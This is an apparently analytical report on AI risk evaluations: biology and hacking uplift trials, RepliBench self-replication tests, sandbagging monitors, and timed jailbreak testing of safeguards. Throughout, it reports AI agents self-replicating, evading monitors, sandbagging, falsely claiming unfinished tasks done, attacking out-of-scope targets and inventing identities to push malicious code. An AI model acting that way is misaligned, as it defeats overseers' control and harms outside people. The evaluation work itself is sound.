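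A small trial by the AI company Reflection is much weaker evidence. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, novices had five hours to plan a virology procedure using either Reflection's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material uplift. But the results were not statistically significant, and the trial compared the models only with each other, so it could not show whether either helped novices more than the internet would. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

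### AISI's findings on novices in the laboratory

AISI has also run internal studies in which novices do the physical work. It reported that novices with access to a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which involve handling chemicals or living material, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The trends report gives no sample size, success rate or result for a comparison group, although AISI said it hoped to publish more.

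Without a comparison group's result, the first finding does not show that the novices succeeded because of the model. Some of them might have succeeded with a search engine.

The second finding does not show it either, because the participants chose how much to use the model. Suppose the model has no effect on anyone, and that 50 of 100 novices are determined and succeed 40% of the time, while the other 50 succeed 10% of the time. If 40 of the determined novices use the model heavily but only 10 of the others do, heavy users will succeed 34% of the time and light users 16%, so the model will appear to roughly double the success rate.

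Success in an experiment can also lead people to use a model more, because those who reach later steps have more to ask about and those who give up early stop asking. To find out whether a model helps, researchers need to decide at random who gets one.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran such a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. One of its researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the trial aimed to find out whether models that outperformed biology experts on tests could also help novices in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results.

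The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, then had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

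Participants received goals but no protocols, so they had to choose their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was success in all three core tasks, which together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the tasks used harmless materials and did not connect into one working process.

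| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA into plasmids (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

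The trial was too small to be more precise because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Its planners had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

This result can still be evidence against a very large effect. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, as they did for AISI's written protocols, about 19 of the 77 people with models would have finished, rather than the four who did.

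Results on the individual tasks suggest a smaller benefit. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where the model group's odds of success were about 1.8 times as high. This fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the model group reached every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

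Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results from all the tasks together. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is plausible.

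The trial also partly tests AISI's remark about heavy users. Within the model group, people who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimated link was positive, but too uncertain to confirm or rule out what AISI had seen.

### How high scores and small uplift can both be true

AISI's test questions compare a model with a PhD-level expert, while Active Site's uplift study compared novices who had a model with novices who had the internet. A model can know more than the expert and still add little if a good video already shows the novice what to do. Both groups in the study rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI.

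Laboratory work also requires completing several tasks in sequence. If a novice has a 50% chance of completing one task and a 20% chance of completing each of two others, the chance of completing all three is 2%. A model that doubles the chance on one of the harder tasks raises this only to 4%. In groups the size of Active Site's, three people would then complete all the tasks instead of one or two, and no trial of that size could reliably detect the difference.

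Novices also get less out of a model than its test scores suggest, because they have to frame the question themselves and recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded a photograph to one. The model group's confidence in the models' usefulness fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group grew more confident that models would have helped. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, notes that real experiments produce ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built from the clean images in scientific papers may miss this difficulty.

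Some of the failures were due to the models. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many people in the model group had requested both right and wrong DNA pieces for the plasmid task, then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted these people among the 56 in the group who chose the right pieces. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) succeeded, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

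In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans counted only 29 people who had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and so could have succeeded. Of these, 41% did. Choosing the pieces is done on a computer, so a better model could help with it directly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the 2025 models' mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But the 29 may have been more able than the rest, so giving everyone the right answer might not raise the whole group's success rate to 41%.

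A trial in hacking, which needs no manual skill, supports the view that poor laboratory technique is not the whole explanation. In the trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND, 157 people of varying skill attempted three multi-step attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, and a random half of them had access to AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly insignificant differences between the groups in how many people completed an attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

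On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical skills. It helped novices most with the first steps, much as models helped Active Site's participants get started. Refusals were another obstacle in the hacking trial. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times.

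Since then, models have learned to complete simulated attacks by themselves, so a novice hacker may no longer need to carry out the steps. A novice in an ordinary laboratory still has to handle the cells and liquids. How much protection this gives is disputed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The success of Active Site's internet group at growing cells supports their argument, though the same group's 6.6% success rate on the full sequence shows that learning one basic skill is not enough to complete a project.

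The trial also gives later studies a baseline. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

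## Tests of the skills needed for self-replication

AISI's self-replication tests concern whether a model could, on its own, copy itself onto other computers where its developer could no longer switch it off. AISI's hacking and laboratory tests mainly concern what people could do with a model's help. Between 2023 and 2025, models improved quickly at simplified versions of the tasks needed for self-replication. The tests measure whether models can do these tasks when instructed, not whether they would try to do them otherwise.

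### The four stages of RepliBench

The tasks come from AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark published in April 2025. To design it, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work backwards from a failure to the events that could cause it. AISI identified four abilities a model would need to spread across the internet, then broke each into parts small enough to test. The benchmark has 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

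The first ability is obtaining the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model. The table, taken from the PDF edition of the AI Security Institute's trends report, gives an example task for each stage and the best score any model had reached by the third quarter of 2025.

| Stage | Example task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures | 80% |
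| Obtaining computing power | Open a cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks | 84% |
| Copying onto new machines | Set up working copies across a network, each able to do the same task | 46% |
| Persisting there | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | 70% |

AISI runs the tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and simulates cloud companies and payment services where it can. In April 2025, it reported results for seven models using pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when AISI counted only the hardest version of each.

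Pass@10 is a generous measure, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The trends report instead uses the average success rate over ten attempts, so its figures are stricter and are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Models from early 2025 did best on tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud provider or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a "know your customer" check, the proof of identity that financial services require, and struggled with the more realistic defences around model weights. AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially because better image generators had appeared since the tests.

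### Growth in scores from 2023 to 2025

AISI measured the trend over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the second quarter of 2025, two closed models had passed 60%. If success rates across the 11 evaluations have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error is about 12 points, so a rise of more than 55 points is far too large to be chance. AISI does not explain how it chose the 11, so the other nine might show a different rate of growth.

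The AI Security Institute concluded that models were best at the early stages, "obtaining compute and money", and struggled with copying and persistence. The scores support this clearly for copying but less well for persistence, where the best model reached 70%, although the other leading models may have done worse. The chart has no separate score for obtaining money, so it cannot show whether models had overcome the identity check.

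A model would have to complete the stages in sequence. If the best score at each stage were one model's chance of passing it, and the stages were independent, that model's chance of passing all four would be 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22%. This is only an illustration, because the best scores may belong to different models and each is an average over several tasks.

A model has to steal its weights only once, because every later copy already has them. On the same assumptions, a copy would have about a 27% chance of producing another on each attempt. To replace itself on average, it would need to make at least four attempts before someone shut it down. The speed at which people detect and remove copies therefore matters as much as the model's skill, and RepliBench does not measure that speed.

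AISI designed the benchmark mainly to support arguments that a model cannot self-replicate. If a model cannot do all the component tasks, it probably cannot replicate. As scores rise, the benchmark provides less reassurance, but even success on every task would not prove that a model can replicate, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require combining them while avoiding detection. In December 2025, AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

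### Simplified AI research tasks

AISI also tests models on simplified AI research and development because of the risk that AI could dramatically speed up AI development. If that happened, past growth in every other test would be a poor guide to the future.

The chart of autonomy skills at the front of the trends report has three lines showing the best results so far on simplified AI research, simplified self-replication and basic precursor skills, which a model needs before it can acquire more hazardous ones. The AI Security Institute says performance on its autonomy tasks is increasing rapidly, but it gives no score for the research tasks, and its autonomy milestone is for hour-long software tasks. The chart's caption refers readers to the section on loss of control, which covers self-replication and deliberate underperformance but not AI research. Without a description of the research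 tasks, the research line is weak evidence of how much real research a model could do.

Developers now assess this ability themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although the model had reached the higher "Critical" threshold for hacking. A test of hacking is evidently a poor substitute for a direct test of research ability. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 also treats automated research as a separate threat from a model acting against its developer's wishes.

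### Ability and inclination

The trends report defines self-replication as a model creating new copies of itself "without being explicitly prompted to do so". RepliBench tells the model what to do, so even a model with a perfect score would not have self-replicated in this sense. AISI said there was not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, but did not describe any search for such attempts. This finding is therefore weaker than a negative result from an experiment designed to provoke them.

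AISI had sounded more worried in April 2025. It cited experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control to achieve a goal they had been given. In other experiments, by Anthropic, models deceived their trainers and tried to copy out their weights when training rewarded behaviour that conflicted with their values. AISI inferred that the main barriers to replication outside the laboratory might be models' abilities rather than their motivations. The two positions are compatible, because the experiments gave models a reason to escape. They show that models can be inclined to escape under some conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

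Scores also depend on a model's willingness to do the tasks. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished a task when they had taken no action. Others identified their environment as simulated and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. All of these count as failures, even if the model had the skill to succeed. Some of the growth from 5% to 60% could therefore come from newer models being more willing to follow instructions. AISI does not separate this effect from improvements in ability.

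In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies had mainly examined whether agents could replicate when directly instructed. Their own evaluation focuses on the risk that an agent replicates because its objectives differ from those people intended.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also fail on purpose to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might then release it without proper safeguards. AISI confirmed that models can underperform when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier.

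AISI looked for unprompted cases by running an automated monitor on more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests. The monitor found no stated intention to underperform in the models' written reasoning, although a few models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. If the transcripts were a random sample and the monitor caught every such statement, finding none in 2,700 would put the rate of these statements below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. If the monitor caught only one statement in ten, the limit would be about 1.1%.

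More seriously, the review could find only intentions that a model had written down. A deliberate failure without a stated reason looks much like an honest mistake, and such mistakes are common on hard tasks. When AISI told models to underperform in trials, this type of monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. AISI accepts that models may be underperforming in ways its monitors cannot detect.

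Such reviews also become less informative as models do more without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had a half-hour time horizon on mathematics problems solved without written reasoning, more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI told the model to underperform in these tests, so they are not evidence that it does so without being told to.

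### Evidence from 2026

AISI announced no new RepliBench score on its blog between the trends report and late October 2026, so the best public evidence on newer models comes from other tests. In March, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

In May, Palisade Research published an experiment that combined several stages of replication. Palisade told agents to break into a chain of computers, copy a model's weights onto each one and start a working replica that could continue the attack. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Min (2026) reported in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the study was said to be the first known demonstration of its kind.

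The experiment answers one objection to RepliBench, that success on separate tasks does not show a model can combine them, but two others remain. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains that Palisade made the computers vulnerable on purpose. The test setup was therefore closer to AISI's weakly defended cyber ranges than to a real company's network. Also, closed models such as Claude have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, an open-weight model. The experiment did not test whether closed models could steal their own weights from their developers, which may be the best-defended stage. Open-weight models would not need to do this because their weights are already public.

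OpenAI tested something closer to that missing stage. It rebuilt parts of its internal systems in an isolated environment and told GPT-6 Astra to carry out a hidden task alongside ordinary programming work. These tasks included transferring protected weights and running an unapproved version of a model. In one run, Astra followed step-by-step instructions to start a model outside OpenAI's monitoring, and a specialised monitor did not flag it. Such cases were rare, and when the monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, almost no attempts both succeeded and escaped notice.

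RepliBench's stages do not cover every way a model could escape human control. For example, a copy running unnoticed inside the developer's data centre would not need to open a cloud account or pass an identity check. Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment" as separate pathways to harm.

The evidence on inclination changed more abruptly in the summer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in July in which agents took unrequested actions against real people and organisations. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 such actions across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer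 to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

The agents were working on the task AISI had set, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. None of them self-replicated or tried to break out of the sandbox. Some had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, and AISI could not establish how far the agents believed they were acting in the real world. Even so, creating false identities and leaving resources for later agents would help a model trying to survive outside human control, and these agents did both without prompting.

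AISI then built a simulation of a similar situation to test GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. The model often considered that it might be in a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

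## Timed attempts by experts to get past safeguards

AISI ran some of its hacking tests with the developers' safeguards switched off, to see what the models could do. It also tests the safeguards themselves: its specialists pose as attackers and record how long they take to get answers that the developer trained the model to refuse. By December 2025 they had succeeded against every system they tested, so the results differ mainly in how long the attack took.

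### How AISI times an attack

Developers usually build safeguards in layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate models, called monitors, that check the conversation and block dangerous replies. Some also ban suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower model then decides whether to block the reply.

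AISI's specialists look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the AISI team that does this work, compares such an attack to a recipe. The attack must work reliably, not just produce one toxic reply, and the answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

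A monitor's average catch rate overstates how well it protects against a reusable attack. In OpenAI's own difficult test cases, GPT-5.6's safeguards caught 80.6% of the hacking content they should have caught. If the misses were random, an attacker who needed five harmful replies in a row would get all five about 0.03% of the time. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can cause the misses deliberately, so all five replies may get through.

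The time needed to get past a model's safeguards measures the attacker's effort, not the model's knowledge. A weak model behind strong safeguards could take days to break and then give useless answers. The AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Most of the effort also goes into finding the jailbreak, and anyone who later obtains it can use it immediately, until the developer fixes the weakness.

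In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a broader scale, modelled on severity scores for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale would grade a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the attack and how easy it is to deploy.

Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and AISI gives only one time for each model, so readers can't tell how much another team's result would differ. Specialists also reuse techniques from earlier tests, so they might break unchanged safeguards faster a year later. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its own staff.

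### The 40-fold comparison

In its best-known result on safeguards, AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Its specialists tried to get each model to help with biological misuse. They broke the earlier model in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new attack. That is about 42 times as long, which AISI rounds to 40.

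Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and AISI did not project that the time would keep growing 40-fold every six months. At that rate, the next model would take 280 hours and the one after that 11,200 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. AISI's 2026 results were far from those figures.

The ratio also depends heavily on the ten-minute figure. If no public attack had existed and the specialists had needed an hour to find one, the same seven hours would have been a sevenfold increase. AISI does not say whether the two models came from the same developer. If they did not, some of the difference may be due to differences between the companies rather than change over time.

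AISI was careful to write that the models with the strongest safeguards were taking longer to break for "certain malicious request categories", and it added in its summary of the findings, "This progress is not universal." The UK government's press release was more enthusiastic, announcing "huge strides" and a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", which sounds like a general advance from each generation to the next. Computer Weekly then wrote of an increase across "multiple model generations".

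The government acknowledged that every system was still vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. But it did not mention that the 40-fold figure covered only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. It also defined safeguards as protections that ensure AI "behaves as intended". That definition would include preventing an agent from attacking a target nobody asked it to attack. AISI's timed tests do not cover this, because they concern people who deliberately misuse a model.

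### Differences between developers, requests and types of access

Davies gave approximate times for two other comparisons, which show how much a result depends on the choice of model and request.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
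| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

Changing the type of request to the same model made almost as much difference as the six months of progress. Davies thinks this is why outsiders find the subject confusing. A developer can accurately report strong safeguard results on biological misuse, and within hours people on social media can post genuine examples of offensive output from the same model.

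This is partly because developers choose where to focus their effort. They may build a monitor for only one kind of misuse, or put their best safeguards on only some of their products. Some subjects are also easier to defend because the requests have few legitimate uses, so a developer can block them without annoying many customers. Hacking is harder, because a company's security staff ask many of the same questions as an intruder. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the safeguards caught 94.8% of the biology content they should have caught, well above the figure for hacking.

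Safeguards can have gaps even within biology. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. SecureBio found something similar in 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology questions. The model refused 66% of the high-risk questions, while the best models refuse over 90%. But SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which questions a model should refuse, so some of the answers may have been within OpenAI's policy.

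Open-weight models were about as quick to break as poorly defended closed ones, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards.

### Capability and resistance to attack

Davies said that AISI had not seen evidence that the improvement came mainly from more capable models recognising tricks and resisting them, which he said people expected when he entered the field.

AISI's figures come from a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan in March and April 2025 and sponsored by AISI and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by leaking private data or taking forbidden actions. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated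 settings, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt succeeded for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

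AISI compared each model's resistance to the selected attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. It found that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better, but capability was a poor predictor of any particular model's resistance. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not proportionally more resistant.

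With so few models, the true relationship could be stronger than the measured one. If AISI's chart covers the same 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, and at the top of that range capability would account for 45% of the variation. The result is good evidence against relying on capability alone, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from greater capability. The competition also tested whether agents kept to their rules, which is a different task from withholding information about biological weapons.

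AISI attributes most of the remaining variation to the effort developers put into building and testing their defences. The gaps between developers and between types of request make this plausible, but AISI has published no measure of effort to compare with the results. It also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the developer does not also improve the model's monitors.

### Results in 2026

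AISI's later timed results mostly concern hacking. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI's specialists had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

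Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies had given for requests outside biology. The models and requests differ, so the two times can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but they suggest that developers had begun to guard against hacking requests as seriously as biology requests. OpenAI had added restrictions on hacking help because GPT-5.5 was better at hacking than earlier models.

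AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds on GPT-5.6, which was released more widely in July. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI fixed them, and AISI attacked again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one before release, but AISI expected to find more.

AISI had more help than a real attacker would. It could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and, in real time, how the classifiers had labelled each message. An outsider would probably have taken longer. AISI's extra access makes the tests better at finding weaknesses but harder to compare with earlier ones, so getting past the safeguards faster would not show that they had become weaker.

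OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. It tested the best one on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. The attack succeeded on 10% of tasks in OpenAI's initial tests of the safeguards and on none after further fixes. This last result covers only one attack, and since AISI succeeded in every round, it is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a new attack.

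FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measured the effort needed for a jailbreak in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the ranking FAR.AI launched in July, which is based on several hundred thousand automated prompts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It then estimated how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find one.

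An attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every subject tested cost $58, and one that worked only for hacking cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The best-protected models would therefore cost at least 240 times as much to jailbreak as the least protected, a far wider gap than the tenfold difference between developers that Davies had described.

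FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with AISI's success in every round of testing. The main reason is probably that FAR.AI's software recombined known techniques with little expert guidance, while AISI's specialists could study the safeguards and adapt. FAR.AI found that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. OpenAI may also have fixed some weaknesses before FAR.AI ran its tests. A high price on the leaderboard is good evidence that a model resists common attacks, but weak evidence that it would resist a specialist.

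Tests of newer models show further improvement, although they measure success rates instead of time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For similar tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. To reduce this problem, it generated half the prompts with an attacker model not used in Astra's training. Those tests also excluded the monitors that protect the public version.

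In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for November 2026, a jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. A single success would still be much less useful to the attacker than a universal jailbreak.

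### The adaptation buffer

AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given level of ability has fallen quickly, so more and more developers can reach that level, and some will not protect their models well. The argument for safeguarding the leading models is that it gives defenders time to adapt. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the gap between when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it in practice.

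If a well-protected model becomes able to find serious flaws in common software six months before a model with no effective safeguards does, software makers have up to six months to use the protected model to find and fix the flaws. They may have longer if they anticipated the ability. Governments can use the same period to strengthen rules and prepare for attacks.

Seven hours of expert work is much shorter than six months, but the safeguards can still preserve much of the buffer if few attackers have the necessary skill or if the developer notices them trying. OpenAI, for example, can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. AISI's times do not measure how many real attackers would give up or lose their accounts before they succeeded. A publicly shared jailbreak would shorten the buffer for everyone, at least until the developer fixed it.

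The buffer also depends on the least protected model that has the dangerous ability. If Claude Fable 5 refuses an attacker, they can try Grok 4.5, so strong safeguards on one model won't delay attackers much if a rival is nearly as capable and its safeguards cost $58 to break. FAR.AI therefore argues for a minimum standard built from defences that some developers already use.

OpenAI tries to use the buffer to give defenders a head start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets security researchers and companies with verified identities use hacking abilities that OpenAI blocks for other users. The head start lasts only until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere, including from open-weight models.

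## The lag between open-weight and closed models

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models match the general ability of the best closed models four to eight months after those models appear. A shorter lag means that safeguards on closed models can provide less time to adapt before open-weight models have the same abilities.

### How AISI calculated four to eight months

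For each leading closed model, the AI Security Institute (AISI) counted the months until an open model with an equal or higher score was released. It used other organisations' data, not its own tests. The lag was four months on eight benchmarks of maths, coding, reasoning and multilingual work from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On METR's time horizons, the lag was eight months, which AISI called an upper bound. AISI did not explain why, but one likely reason is that METR tests few open models, so an untested one may have caught up sooner.

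AISI suggested two explanations for the difference between the figures. Developers that aren't in the lead may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks like those in the index, or open models may have more trouble with the long, many-step tasks that METR uses. The first explanation would mean that the four-month figure is too low, while under the second both figures could be correct for different kinds of work.

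The summary of the Frontier AI Trends Report states that the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed over two years. But the detailed section states that it narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and that its size after that depended on the test.

AISI also defined an "open-source" model strictly, as one whose parameters, code and training data are all freely available. Probably none of the leading open models in the comparison met that definition. The strongest open models of 2025 included DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI lists all four as open-weight, and none of their developers published the training data. The lag of four to eight months therefore applies to open-weight models, the term AISI used in its 2026 work.

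### Closed models with no match yet

If no open model has matched a closed one, there is no lag to count. AISI marked such models on its chart with dotted lines, but an average over the matched pairs leaves them out. This invented example shows the effect in October 2025:

| Closed model | Released | First open match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | July 2024 | 6 months |
| B | July 2024 | December 2024 | 5 months |
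| C | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| D | February 2025 | None yet | More than 8 months |
| E | May 2025 | None yet | More than 5 months |

The lag seems to be shrinking, but this trend is false because a recent closed model can enter the average only if an open model matched it quickly. The matched models have an average lag of five months, and D has already gone unmatched for longer than any of them. Even if open models caught up with D and E immediately, the average would be 5.6 months. If D took ten months in total and E took nine, it would be 6.8.

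Epoch AI avoids this problem by taking the best open-weight model available each day and working back to the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. In the example, the best open model of October 2025 matches C but not D, so Epoch measures the lag from D's release in February and gets eight months instead of five.

The measured lag still depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and recalculates the scores on random resamples of the results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months under this lenient rule, and six months under a strict rule that requires the open model's score to be higher outright. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored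 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 is therefore at least five months behind under the strict rule, but the two may count as level under the lenient one because their error ranges overlap.

Epoch AI, using an earlier version of the index, found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It warned in 2026 that its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and leading companies do not always release their best models.

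### AISI's hacking tests in July 2026

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the lag based on its own tests. It found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

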